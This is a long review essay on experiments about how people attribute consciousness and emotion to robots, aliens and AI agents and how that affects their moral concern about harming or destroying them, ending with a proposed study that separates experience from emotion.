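Suppose researchers tell participants that a robot's owners dismantled it, ask how wrong this was, and then ask how much the robot could feel. The second answer could be too high because the story prompted participants to look for a victim, or because participants who have just called the act very wrong may want to justify that answer. Either way, the attribution would partly result from the judgement that researchers want it to explain.

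The order of the questions could especially distort the comparison with a company, because people can see a dissolved company's employees as the victims, whereas a dismantled robot has no employees. It could therefore widen the gap between how much feeling people attribute to the robot and to the company, and make feeling look like a better explanation of their judgements than it is.

Participants could also be biased towards attributing less feeling. If they read that recycling the robot will provide parts for their own phones, they may prefer to think that it feels nothing, as people do with animals they eat. Researchers who want to measure attributed feeling should therefore avoid scenarios in which the owner is cruel or participants benefit from the robot's destruction.

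Asking about feeling first doesn't solve the problem, because the question may make participants give feeling more weight when they judge the dismantling. It is better to randomise the order and compare people's answers to whichever question comes first. But this won't help if everyone has already read that the owners dismantled the robot. Wieringa and colleagues, for example, put George's description and Dr Richardson's treatment of him on the same page, before any questions.

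Researchers could instead ask half of the participants about the robot's feelings before they learn what happens to it, and the other half afterwards. The difference between the groups' answers would estimate how much the attribution changes when people read about the dismantling. If that change is about as large as the effect of stabbing George in the first replication (0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5), the experiment would need around 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

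Researchers can go further by using separate samples. One group reads only a description of each agent and rates how much it can feel, and another group reads about its destruction and rates how wrong that is, so nobody's answer to one question can affect their answer to the other. Researchers can then check whether the second group objects more to destroying the agents that the first group rated as feeling more. They can't check whether individuals who attribute more feeling are also more concerned, and they need many agents because each one contributes only one pair of averages. Separate samples also don't remove the concern people already have, since someone rating a kitten's feelings probably already cares about kittens.

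To test whether concern causes the attribution, researchers can keep the description of an agent fixed and vary people's reason to care about it. All participants might read that a robot detects damage and moves away from it. Half then learn that they will look after the robot for a week, and half that somebody else will. If the future caretakers attribute more feeling to the robot, its description can't explain the difference.

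Participants who read the same description may still imagine different robots. Someone who expects to spend a week with the robot may picture it as friendlier, or read its description more carefully. Researchers can test for this by asking participants what they remember and what else they assumed, preferably at the end, so that these questions can't influence the main answers.

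## How much do signs of consciousness count beside likeness to humans?

People may care about a robot because it looks human or behaves well, not only because it seems able to feel. To find out how much each feature counts, researchers have described imaginary aliens and artificial agents and varied their features separately. Signs of consciousness count for a lot. Human-like biology, a human-like body and good behaviour also count, probably not only because they lead people to attribute consciousness.

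### Aliens in a fire

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, ran three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults. In the first, participants read that scientists on a distant planet had sorted its alien species into eight pairs. The two species in each pair differed in only one trait, which the story illustrated with two findings. A fire then trapped a group of each species, and participants chose which group the scientists should save. Afterwards, participants rated how conscious each species was, from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately left "conscious" undefined, so some participants may have taken it to mean something other than having experiences.

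Five of the traits came from a classification of animal consciousness by Birch, Schnell and Clayton, and the findings resembled results from psychologists' tests on animals. In the pair about visual experience, one species could tell very similar shades of red apart and could learn that a flash of light meant a treat one second later. The other could see and learn, but not well enough to do either. In the pair about self-awareness, one species rubbed dirt off its forehead after seeing it in a mirror, and hid when caught stealing food.

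The other three traits were physical. In the size pair, one species was the size of a child and the other the size of a paperclip. In the body pair, one species had two limbs and eyes side by side, while the other had five limbs and one eye above the other. In the biology pair, one species had red blood and DNA made of the same four bases as human DNA, while the other had yellow blood and entirely different bases.

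### How the staircase works

Mazor and colleagues varied the group sizes to measure how strongly people preferred one species over the other, since choices between equal groups would have shown only which one they preferred. They used a staircase, in which each participant's choice set the numbers for the next. The first participant in a chain chose between ten aliens with the trait and ten without it. The group with the trait always stayed at ten. If a participant saved that group, the next participant saw one more alien without the trait. Otherwise, the next participant saw one fewer.

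Suppose the first four participants all save the aliens with the trait. The fifth then chooses between ten aliens with it and 14 without it. If she saves the 14, the sixth participant sees 13 without it. In a long chain, the number of aliens without the trait should settle around the point where half the participants would save each group.

This is a tipping point for the whole sample, and it can differ a lot from how a typical participant values the two species. If most people always save the larger group, the tipping point will stay close to ten even if everyone else cares a great deal about the trait.

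### Results from the short chains

The first experiment had 50 participants, in five chains of ten. The table shows how much each trait raised the consciousness rating, and the average number of aliens without the trait at the end of the chains.

| Trait | Increase in consciousness rating | Final number without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Richer visual experience | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Planning for the future | 10.9 | 13.6 |
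| Combining information across senses and eyes | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| Human-like biology | 9.9 | 13.6 |
| Finer evaluation of good and bad | Not reliable | 12.0 |
| Self-awareness | 17.2 | 11.6 |
| Larger size | Not reliable | About 10 |
| Human-like appearance | Not reliable | About 10 |

Mazor and colleagues acknowledge that ten choices per chain were probably too few for the numbers to settle. Even if everyone in a chain saved the aliens with the trait, the number could reach only 20. An average of 14.4 means that about 36 of the 50 participants saved the aliens with richer visual experience, and 11.6 means that about 29 saved the self-aware ones. The averages therefore show which aliens people tended to save, but not how many of one kind they would trade for ten of the other.

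To check whether the differences were due to chance, the researchers simulated people who saved the larger group 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The simulated average ended above 11 or below 9 in 368 of 10,000 runs. In the real data, all five mental traits and human-like biology ended above 11.

Self-awareness raised perceived consciousness more than any other trait, but of the five mental traits, it had the smallest effect on rescue. Across all eight traits, the effects on consciousness and rescue correlated at 0.48, which could easily be due to chance. Without self-awareness, the correlation was 0.97. However, leaving out the trait that fits worst normally strengthens a correlation, and the researchers had not expected this exception.

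Finer evaluation also had a fairly weak effect, but this is little evidence against Wyrwa's affective stance, because the two species compared both had good and bad moods.

### Results from the longer chains

The second experiment had 212 participants in two chains of 105 and 107, long enough for the numbers to settle in most cases. Each pair now differed in a single finding, and the story no longer included the scientists' interpretation of it. The researchers did not preregister the first two experiments (that is, publish their plans beforehand), but they did preregister the third, which repeated the second with 390 people in three chains of 130.

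These are the averages from the second experiment, leaving out the first ten steps of each chain.

| Finding about one species | Number of the other species that balanced ten of it |
|---|---|
| Tells similar shades of red apart | 16.2 |
| Links a light with a delayed treat | 14.6 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has DNA made of the same bases as human DNA | 12.2 |
| Has eyes side by side | 11.1 |
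| Has red blood | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hides when caught stealing | 9.7 |

The figure for the mirror is less certain than the others because its two chains averaged 13.6 and 11.5. In the third experiment, the number was reliably above ten for everything except limbs and hiding. On average, the four mental findings also raised consciousness ratings by 6.2 points more than the four physical ones did.

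Self-awareness was again an exception. Recognising oneself in a mirror raised perceived consciousness more than any other finding in both experiments, but telling shades of red apart raised a species' chance of rescue more than mirror recognition did. Hiding raised perceived consciousness by about eight points in the second experiment but didn't make rescue more likely. People may sympathise less with a thief that hides because it seems to know that stealing is wrong, but that wouldn't explain the mirror result.

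This time the researchers had planned a test of the exception. They compared every way of leaving out two of the eight findings. The effects on perceived consciousness and rescue correlated most strongly without the mirror and hiding findings, at 0.99 in both experiments. With all eight findings, the correlation was 0.73 in the second experiment and 0.69 in the third, so differences in perceived consciousness account for about half of the variation in how much the findings affected rescue.

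Some of this agreement may have other causes. Participants always chose whom to save before they rated consciousness, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choices. The mental findings are also signs of ability, so a species that learns and remembers better may seem cleverer as well as more conscious. Participants didn't rate how intelligent the aliens seemed. Since intelligence protected the aliens in Sytsma and Machery's experiments, it could account for part of the effect here too.

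The dilemma bears more directly on destruction than a question about pain would, because the group participants don't save will die. But that group dies in a fire, which most people would expect to hurt, so participants may have saved the species with richer experience partly because they thought it would suffer more.

### Why red blood matters

Human-like biology made aliens seem more conscious and also made people more likely to save them. In all three experiments, participants who saved the biologically human-like aliens rated them as more conscious than the others, while the ratings of those who saved the other group did not reliably differ between the two. This is consistent with people protecting human-like biology because they take it as a sign of consciousness. But participants who had just let the human-like aliens die may have preferred to think those aliens were no more conscious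 than the others. Religious beliefs could also have influenced both the choices and the ratings.

According to the paper's abstract, beliefs about consciousness "partly explain" the moral significance of biological similarity. But Mazor and colleagues found no evidence of this in a further preregistered experiment, reported in the supplement. The 502 participants read about three alien species that differed only in the colour of their blood, and could save 11 green-blooded aliens, ten yellow-blooded ones or ten red-blooded ones. Half read that all three species had blood of the same temperature, and the other half read that all three were equally conscious and experienced the world "in the exact same way".

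| What participants read | Saved 11 green | Saved 10 red | Saved 10 yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal temperature | 227 | 23 | 1 |
| Equal consciousness | 218 | 29 | 4 |

Nearly nine in ten people saved the largest group. Of the 57 who didn't, 52 saved the red-blooded aliens, accepting one more death to do so. If red blood mattered only as a sign of consciousness, this preference should have disappeared among people who read that all the aliens were equally conscious. Instead, they saved the red-blooded aliens slightly more often than the other participants did, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

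Because so few people saved the red-blooded aliens, the experiment can't rule out a small role for consciousness. On a rough calculation, the statement about equal consciousness is unlikely to have reduced the share who saved them by more than three percentage points, about a third of the 9% in the temperature group. This assumes that participants believed the statement. The comprehension question asked only how the species differed, so some may still have thought that red-blooded aliens were more conscious.

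The experiment also helps explain why the staircase gave red blood a value of only 10.9. Most people ignore blood colour and count lives, which keeps the value close to ten, but a minority care enough about blood colour to give up a life. DNA had a larger effect in the staircase, but nobody has repeated this test with DNA.

### Choosing between artificial agents

For artificial agents, which unlike aliens are not alive, the closest comparison is a conjoint experiment in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024). Market researchers often use conjoint experiments to find out what customers value. They show people pairs of products whose features vary at random, then work out from the choices how much each feature matters.

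In this study, 1,163 people in the United States each saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and said which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied on 11 features, of which each participant saw seven, the same seven in every pair. For example, one being might cooperate with humans "to a great extent", have a robot-like body and serve as a subject of scientific experiments, while the other was uncooperative, had no body and provided companionship. Because the researchers varied the features at random, they could estimate the effect of each one by comparing how often participants chose beings with and without it.

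| Feature | Compared with | Effect on being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | Not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | No body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | 12.2 |
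| Uses human language to a great extent | Not at all | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program to a great extent | Not at all | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to a great extent | Somewhat | 8.4 |
| Robot-like body | No body | 6.6 |

A being's purpose also mattered. People were 8 to 12 points less likely to pick a being that worked for a business, provided entertainment or served as an experimental subject than one that provided companionship.

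Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so beings were chosen 50% of the time on average. The figure for moral judgement means that participants chose beings that never acted on moral judgements about 38% of the time, compared with about 62% for beings that did so to a great extent.

These effects show how people rank artificial beings, but not how much they care about them, because even people who thought that harming a machine could never be wrong had to choose between them. *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier version of the paper by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, reports that the effects were much the same for such people as for everyone else, except possibly the effect of intelligence.

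### Why good behaviour and a human-like body ranked so high

Ladak and colleagues call the four strongest features prosocial, meaning that they help a being get on well with humans. They suggest that people see AI as a threat to their jobs, identity or survival, and care about an AI only if it seems to mean well. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how threatening people found the beings.

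The earlier version explains the same choices differently, using the psychologist Nick Haslam's distinction between traits that seem fundamental to human nature, such as warmth and emotion, and traits that set humans apart from other animals, such as language and higher reasoning. On this view, people care more about agents that seem human, especially those that show warmth and emotion. That would explain why cooperation and emotion mattered more than language or a complex program.

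The experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because a warm, cooperative machine seems both more human and less dangerous. The researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, and almost half mentioned features that made the AI seem more human. That slightly favours the human-likeness explanation, although people don't always know why they chose as they did.

Expressing emotion is hard to classify as good behaviour, because a machine that expresses rage isn't being prosocial. It is also the clearest sign of feeling among the 11 features, so its high rank is what one would expect if attributed experience mattered. The weaker effect of avoiding damage fits that view less well, since animals avoid damage partly because it hurts. But people may not take avoiding damage as a sign of feeling in a machine. Few think, for example, that a robot vacuum cleaner stops at the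 top of the stairs because it is afraid of falling.

The figure for a human-like body also partly reflects having a body at all. A robot-like body added 6.6 points, so looking human added another 9.3, about as much as running a complex program did. Some people may find it easier to imagine harming something with a body. Others may favour things that look like them, as Ladak and colleagues suggest.

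Ladak and colleagues argue in the earlier version that the human-like body matters in itself, because participants also read about features that suggest a mind, such as emotion expression. But the descriptions covered only what each being did, and participants could still have inferred from a human-like body that the being felt more. In the experiments on aliens, even the position of a species' eyes affected how conscious it seemed. Each participant also saw only seven features, so some didn't see the line about emotions.

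A human-like body added about as much for beings that expressed emotions as for those that didn't. If it worked mainly by suggesting feelings, one might expect it to matter less when the description already suggested them. This only weakly supports an effect separate from perceived feelings, because a human-like body could also make the expressed emotions more convincing. A better test would ask participants how much each being could feel, then check whether they still favoured human-like beings over others that they thought felt equally little.

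### What happens when the description says that an AI can feel

In more recent experiments, participants read explicit statements about whether an AI could feel. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people in the United States. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant, which felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room in one version and felt nothing in another.

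The description changed beliefs about Corion far more than it changed moral concern. In the second experiment, with 256 participants, it raised Corion's perceived sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100. Agreement that fairness applies to robots and AIs rose by only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement that people should treat them well rose by about 0.3 points, just short of statistical significance. Both effects were clearer in the two larger experiments that followed, but still small.

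The experiments probably understate how much people cared about Corion, the agent they had read about, because the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. A person might come to care about Corion without changing their mind about chatbots or factory robots. The results therefore may not mean that attributing feelings to an agent has little effect on concern for it.

In the last two experiments, Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion was autonomous, for example whether it could turn itself on and choose its own goals. Concern was lowest when Corion could neither feel nor act autonomously. In the final and largest experiment, either capacity alone raised concern, and having both raised it no further. Autonomy therefore raised concern even when participants had just read that Corion felt nothing. Describing Corion as autonomous also made it seem more sentient, but probably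 not by enough to explain the whole effect.

### A humanoid robot and a begging chatbot

A human-like body is not enough to make adults think that a robot can suffer. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, told 156 American adults about someone who pushed over or insulted a boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults rated the boy's hurt at 2.3, the robot's at 0.8 and the bear's at 0.9. They gave the robot far more Agency than the bear but almost no more Experience (the robot and the bear both averaged 0.3).

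Ratings of hurt correlated strongly with attributed Experience but not reliably with Agency. The link with Experience is limited evidence of concern, because asking whether a push hurt the robot is nearly the same as asking whether it can feel. The answers about punishment may be a better guide. Adults wanted the culprit punished almost as much for attacking the robot as for attacking the boy, and less for attacking the bear, though they thought the robot and the bear were about equally unhurt. They may have been thinking of the robot's price or owner.

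A sample of 116 children aged 4 to 13, by contrast, rated the robot's hurt at 2.4 on average, not reliably lower than the 2.8 for the boy. They also attributed much more Experience to the robot than adults did, at 1.8. People therefore made very different judgements about the same body, depending on whether they thought the robot had feelings.

An AI's behaviour can deter people from harming it even when they doubt that it has feelings. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o. In each round they could harm the chatbot for a small bonus or spare it. It vividly acted out suffering when harmed and thanked them when spared. Participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, but on average they harmed the chatbot in only 1.4 of the three rounds, and less often in later rounds.

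Some participants may have spared the chatbot because they weren't certain that it felt nothing. Others may have disliked reading its pleas, much as people look away from a violent film, or may not have wanted to seem cruel to the researchers. Comparing it with a chatbot that reacted to harm with a neutral error message would make the result more informative. If people harmed the second chatbot much more often, and this held even among those who were certain that neither chatbot could feel, the begging itself would be responsible.

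### How far body and behaviour depend on attributed consciousness

When an agent behaves as if it perceives or feels, people probably care more about it partly because they think it is conscious. In the experiments on aliens, findings about a species that made it seem more conscious usually also made people more likely to save it. The children who attributed more feeling to a robot than adults did also thought it was hurt more. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had separated how conscious an agent seemed from how intelligent it seemed.

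Good behaviour towards humans probably also has its own effect. People have reasons to protect a cooperative machine, such as trust or gratitude, that don't depend on its experiences. But attributed consciousness could still contribute, since Swiderska and Küster found that people saw more mind in helpful robots than in harmful ones.

Likeness to humans looks the most independent of the three, at least for biology, because people still preferred aliens with red blood when told explicitly that all the aliens had the same experiences. The evidence that a human-like body has an independent effect is weaker, because nobody has run the equivalent test with robots. If the result carries over, people would favour a humanoid robot over a company even if they thought neither could feel anything.

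## Is it consciousness as such, or emotion, that matters to people?

Most of the robots that researchers have described as conscious could also suffer, enjoy things or be afraid. People who object to destroying such a robot may do so because they think it has experiences of some kind, or only because they think it has emotions. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to consider an agent that experiences colours and sounds but never enjoys or minds anything. If the phenomenal stance is right, people will care about this agent at least a little, but if Wyrwa's affective stance is right, they will care about it no more than about a camera.

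Much of the dispute is about which concepts ordinary people use. Philosophers put pain, joy and seeing red in one category because there is something it is like to have each of them. If other people don't group these states together, this shared feature is less likely to be what makes them care about an agent.

### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, argue that philosophers and ordinary people think about experience in markedly different ways. In their main experiment, participants read about either a human or Jimmy, a simple robot that doesn't look human. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, describes the two stories. In one, the agent finds a red box among boxes of other colours and puts it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gives the agent an electric shock,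 and the agent doesn't try to move it again. Participants then rated whether the agent saw red or felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that, on average, ordinary people tended to say that the robot, Jimmy, saw red (5.15) but did not feel pain (2.54). Philosophers leaned towards saying that he didn't see red either (3.48). The philosophers seem to have based both answers on whether there is anything it is like to be Jimmy. Ordinary people must have been thinking about something else. The difference between the groups is probably real, because a project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy found it again.

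According to Sytsma, people also denied that Jimmy felt anger. In a later version, some participants read that Jimmy's face appeared on a computer monitor and changed expression. They still tended to say that he could see but couldn't feel pain.

Sytsma and Machery first explained these answers by valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Pain is unpleasant and seeing red is neutral, so perhaps people's idea of subjective experience covers only states that feel good or bad. An experiment on smell fitted this explanation, since people were less willing to say that a robot could smell bananas or vomit than something neutral. If the explanation were correct, it would fit Wyrwa's view well, because people thinking about experience would already be thinking about something close to emotion.

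But Sytsma later gave up this explanation, and now thinks that people regard colours as qualities of objects and pains as qualities of bodies. On this view, people say Jimmy sees red because they think the red is on the box, and deny that he feels pain because they think there is none in his metal arm. If so, their answers show where they think colours and pains are, but are little evidence of whether emotion matters to them.

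### What it means to say that a robot sees

Alternatively, participants may have taken "seeing red" to mean picking out red things by sight, which a robot can do without experiencing anything. In *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, McLaughlin and Rose (2018) distinguish seeing from having visual experiences. They mention blindsight, in which people respond to things they see without visually experiencing them, and suspect that butterflies see without having any experiences.

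Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that participants said Jimmy saw red because they had no other way to say that he had processed information about the colour. They therefore let participants choose from a list that included "detected green" and "located the green box". Only 28% of 25 people agreed that Jimmy "saw green", compared with 57% of 28 people who read about a human called Timmy. However, only half agreed that Timmy had detected green, although he had just picked out the green box, so something about the list seems to have made people reluctant to agree.

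Sytsma repeated the study four times, gradually making the wording more uniform, changing the order of the options and finally removing "detected". The share of participants who said that Jimmy saw rose from 42% to about two thirds. They could instead have said that he located or identified the box, so they did not choose "saw" merely because no other description was available.

This still doesn't show that they thought he had a visual experience. Sytsma and Ozdemir tried to find out in 2019 by asking whether Jimmy *experienced* red, and the ratings hardly changed. But the word "experience" is also ambiguous. We can say that a falling rock experiences acceleration, and Reuter reports that people use the word differently in everyday conversation than philosophers of consciousness do.

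The philosopher Brian Talbot objected instead that participants had answered without much thought. Sytsma and Machery responded with three more studies. In two, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test of how readily people override a tempting first answer. In the third, participants read the story on a printout so poor that they had to slow down. Most people still said that Jimmy saw the colour, including those who did well on the test.

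### Is there an ordinary concept of phenomenal consciousness?

People rarely talk about consciousness in the philosophers' sense. Reuter searched a database of tens of thousands of conversations between young people and their caregivers. Children used "hurt" 4,348 times, "angry" 718 times and "itch" 43 times. The only child to use a word like "conscious" was a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit, where the word meant awake.

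People can have a concept without having a word for it, so researchers look at which mental states people group together. Kara Weisman and colleagues asked participants to rate a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, on many capacities. The ratings formed three groups, one including pain, hunger and fear, another including pride and embarrassment, and a third including seeing, remembering and making choices. The split between seeing and pain therefore doesn't depend on the scenario with Jimmy and his boxes.

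Reuter is nevertheless fairly optimistic that people recognise visual experience as experience. In several studies, participants grouped dreaming and vivid imagining with feelings rather than with thoughts. A person dreaming about a red box isn't using colour to find anything, so people more naturally think of what the dream is like. These results are good evidence that the focus of the question matters. But dreams are often frightening or pleasant, which may be why participants grouped them with feelings.

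Even when people attribute pain to something, they don't necessarily attribute an experience to it. Reuter and Sytsma described soldiers who are badly injured in battle but notice no pain until afterwards. About 70% of participants said that such a soldier has a pain during the battle but doesn't feel it, although most philosophers think that an unfelt pain is impossible. Researchers should therefore ask participants whether something *feels* pain.

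Wyrwa concluded in 2022 that nobody had yet shown whether ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Seeing red and feeling pain are both experiences, but they are alike in other ways too. For example, both are automatic, and both provide information that may help someone survive. If people had treated them alike, it could have been for one of those reasons. A better test would cover all the types of state that philosophers call phenomenal, including emotions, perceptions, bodily sensations, mental images, thoughts and the sense of self. It would also include mental states that philosophers don't regard as phenomenal, and check whether ordinary people separate the two groups in the same way. None of the 16 papers in Wyrwa's review did this.

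The evidence that people ordinarily have a concept of phenomenal consciousness also has problems. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, concludes that people have a notion of what experiences are like, although they think of it as something physical. But he explained to participants what an "experiencer" was before asking them about experiencers, which, as Wyrwa points out, tests how people use a concept they have just learnt. This problem is hard to avoid, because any explanation clear enough to identify phenomenal consciousness may also teach people the concept.

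### Human brains in robot bodies

Bryce Huebner examined the connection with moral concern in 2010. In his first experiment, 95 people each read about one of four beings: an ordinary human, a human with a computer processor for a brain, a robot with a human brain, or a robot with a processor. They rated their agreement that it believed that 2 + 2 = 4 and that it felt pain. Belief ratings didn't differ reliably between the four, but pain ratings were higher for the ordinary human than for the other three.

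People disagreed about the mixed cases. Of the 25 who read about the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, eight disagreed and six did neither. For the robot with a human brain, nine agreed, seven disagreed and seven did neither.

The second experiment, with 109 people, asked about an emotion instead of pain. The ordinary human scored higher than both beings with processors, but not reliably higher than the robot with a human brain. Perhaps people think a brain is enough for emotion, whereas pain also needs flesh. However, fewer than 30 people read about each being. Neither experiment reliably showed that brains and bodies matter more for feelings than for beliefs.

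Huebner argues that people distinguish "mere things" from subjects of moral concern largely by the mental states they attribute to them. He thinks that philosophers' disputes over phenomenal consciousness miss a link between pain and emotion in ordinary thinking. In an unpublished study, he and Jesse Prinz tested this on a case close to destruction, in which a scientist turned off an android that looked and behaved like an ordinary human and erased its program without asking its permission. Some participants read that the android felt pain when damaged, and others that it had hopes, fears and other emotional feelings. On a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden), participants rated the act 3.10 on average for the android that felt pain and 3.21 for the one that had emotions.

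Huebner suggests that pain and emotion had similar effects because both have an affective component. That is plausible, but the phenomenal stance could also explain the result, because both androids had experiences. A third android that could only see and hear would have helped separate the two explanations. With 89 participants, the study also can't rule out a half-point difference between the effects of pain and emotion, in either direction.

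The averages are a bigger problem for the general hypothesis. Participants read that the android could feel pain or fear, yet still leaned slightly towards saying that erasing it was acceptable. They may not have believed the description, or may have assumed that the scientist owned the android. Without a version in which the android felt nothing, we can't tell whether its feelings made any difference.

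### Robots that behave like babies and koalas

McLaughlin and Rose tested whether people will attribute sensations to a robot that behaves exactly as a conscious being does. Participants read about Kymoto, an imaginary Japanese company that makes robot babies to teach teenagers about childcare. One robot, Jane-R, looks exactly like Jane, a two-week-old human. Jane-R needs her nappy changed and cries if someone pinches her, but she is made of silicon and steel. Nobody could tell the two apart by spending a day with them.

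Participants then read that a bee stung both babies, a fly landed on their noses, the sun shone on them, and someone pressed on their arms. They rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that each baby felt a sensation of pain, itching, warmth or pressure. They answered similar questions about koalas, praying mantises, Venus flytraps and robots that behaved like each of these. The two experiments had 81 and 170 participants after exclusions.

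People were far more willing to attribute the sensations to the living things than to the robots. They were more willing to attribute them even to a Venus flytrap than to a robot baby. So behaving and looking like us is not enough to convince most people that something feels. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that people think the flytrap is made of material more like ours, though they didn't test this.

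The answers about warmth and pressure are the most relevant to the dispute about emotion. A person can feel pressure on their arm without liking or disliking it. If people denied robots only pleasant and unpleasant states, they should have been about as willing to say that robots feel pressure as that Jimmy saw red, but they mostly denied them pressure as well. The wording may explain the difference, because "sees red" can describe what a camera does, while "feels a sensation of pressure" more clearly describes an experience. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test also tended to be less willing to attribute sensations to the robots, whereas Sytsma and Machery had found no link between test scores and saying that Jimmy saw red.

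This suggests that people can deny a robot neutral experiences as well as unpleasant ones when the question is clearly about experience. But all four sensations were bodily, so people might think that bodily sensations require living tissue. Participants also had a reason to distrust the robots' behaviour, since Kymoto had designed the robot babies to imitate real ones. And they rated each robot before its living counterpart, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. McLaughlin and Rose didn't ask how wrong it would be to harm or destroy the robots, so their results bear on attribution and not directly on concern.

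### Wyrwa's alternative

Wyrwa objects that the phenomenal stance requires ordinary people to recognise that experiences are phenomenal, while research such as the experiment with Jimmy suggests that they lack this concept. His own earlier paper weakens the objection, because if nobody has tested for the concept properly, its apparent absence can't count for much against the phenomenal stance. The research does at least put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that people have the concept.

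His second objection is that supporters of the phenomenal stance often treat experiences and emotions as the same thing. Seeing a grey wall is an experience but not an emotional one, and some emotions are arguably not conscious. A man may snap at his colleagues all morning and realise only at lunch that he has been angry. If researchers describe a robot as feeling afraid, participants learn that it has both an experience and an emotion, and either could make them care about it.

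This objection applies to much of the evidence for the hypothesis. Gray and her colleagues didn't ask about seeing colours in their survey, for example, and Corion, the imaginary office assistant, enjoyed a cool breeze. Such studies can show that people care about beings they think can suffer or enjoy things, but not that they would care about a being with purely neutral experiences.

Wyrwa's third objection is to the idea, which he ascribes to the phenomenal stance, that people care more about others the more phenomenal states they attribute to them. He argues that attributing conscious states affects how people perceive moral agents as well as moral patients, and his experiments indicate that some of these attributions make something seem *less* of a moral patient.

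That is a serious problem for the claim that every additional experience raises concern, but less of one for the claim that people care only about beings they think have some experience. The states that lower concern may do so for reasons unrelated to being conscious. For example, if moral typecasting is right, an agent that consciously weighs up its options may look more like someone who acts on others and less like a potential victim. Researchers could test this by describing the same deliberation as conscious in one story and unconscious in another. If concern fell equally in both, consciousness wouldn't be the cause.

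Wyrwa's alternative, the affective stance, ties people's concern for an agent to the emotions and moods they attribute to it. Pain fits this account most naturally if people respond to its unpleasantness. They would then have little sympathy for a robot that registered an injury but didn't mind it, even if it consciously felt something.

Wyrwa's affective stance and Robbins and Jack's phenomenal stance both rely on empathy, but empathy supports Wyrwa's view better. It is easy to see how sharing another being's distress could motivate someone to help. It is much less clear what it would mean to share another being's experience of seeing a grey wall, or why that would move anyone to protect that being. Empathy may therefore explain only concern for beings with emotions.

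The affective stance predicts that people will care no more about an agent that sees but has no emotions than about a machine that processes the same images without experiencing them. Giving the agent sharper vision, hearing and a sense of smell should not increase their concern, but giving it a single mood should. People might still object to destroying the agent because it is useful, beautiful or intelligent, but its visual experiences should not add to their objection.

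### In defence of the phenomenal stance

A defender can reply that people don't need a general concept of experience to respond to particular experiences, just as a toddler who is gentle with dogs, cats and rabbits may have no concept of a mammal. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly says of Sytsma and Ozdemir's results that people may lack a single concept of phenomenal consciousness but still have separate concepts of what pain is like, what seeing red is like, and so on.

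This reply answers Wyrwa's first objection but not his second. If only experiences such as pain, fear and joy make people care, the affective stance describes their behaviour more precisely.

The better defence is that emotions matter to people because someone feels them. Suppose a programmer gives a warehouse robot a variable called "fear", which rises near ledges and makes the robot back away. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with deleting the variable, or the robot. If they learnt that the robot actually dreads the ledges, many would feel differently, even though the robot behaves the same way and its fear plays the same role in both cases. On this view, people care about a being only if they think it has experiences, and its emotions largely determine how much they care. That would explain why studies of suffering robots seem to support both stances.

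Some evidence also suggests that experience matters without emotion. People favoured the aliens that could tell similar shades of red apart, although those aliens may also have seemed more intelligent. The sentence about Acme and the purple square sounded as strange as the one about pain, which suggests that people don't attribute neutral experiences to companies either. Neither finding directly shows that people care about a being they think has experiences but no emotions.

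### How to separate experience from emotion

Researchers could test the two stances with a story about a machine that runs a remote weather station. Its owners plan to switch it off painlessly and erase it, and it will not know beforehand. In every version, it does its job equally well, understands the same amount and behaves the same way.

One group of participants reads that the machine has no experiences or emotions. A second group reads that it consciously sees the instruments and hears the wind, but that none of this is ever pleasant or unpleasant to it. A third reads that it has states that work exactly like fear and contentment, but that it experiences nothing. A fourth reads that it consciously feels fear and contentment. Everyone rates how wrong it would be to erase the machine and how bad this would be for the machine.

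The table shows how concern should compare with concern for the first machine on three views.

| Machine | Any experience matters | Any emotion matters | Only felt emotion matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences, no emotions | Higher | Same | Same |
| Emotions, no experiences | Same | Higher | Same |
| Felt emotions | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Comparing the first two machines would test the phenomenal stance in its original form against the affective stance. The machine with unfelt emotions would test whether emotions matter to people only because someone feels them. If people cared only about the machine that feels its emotions, both stances would be partly right. Concern would require consciousness, as the phenomenal stance implies, but experience without emotion would not be enough.

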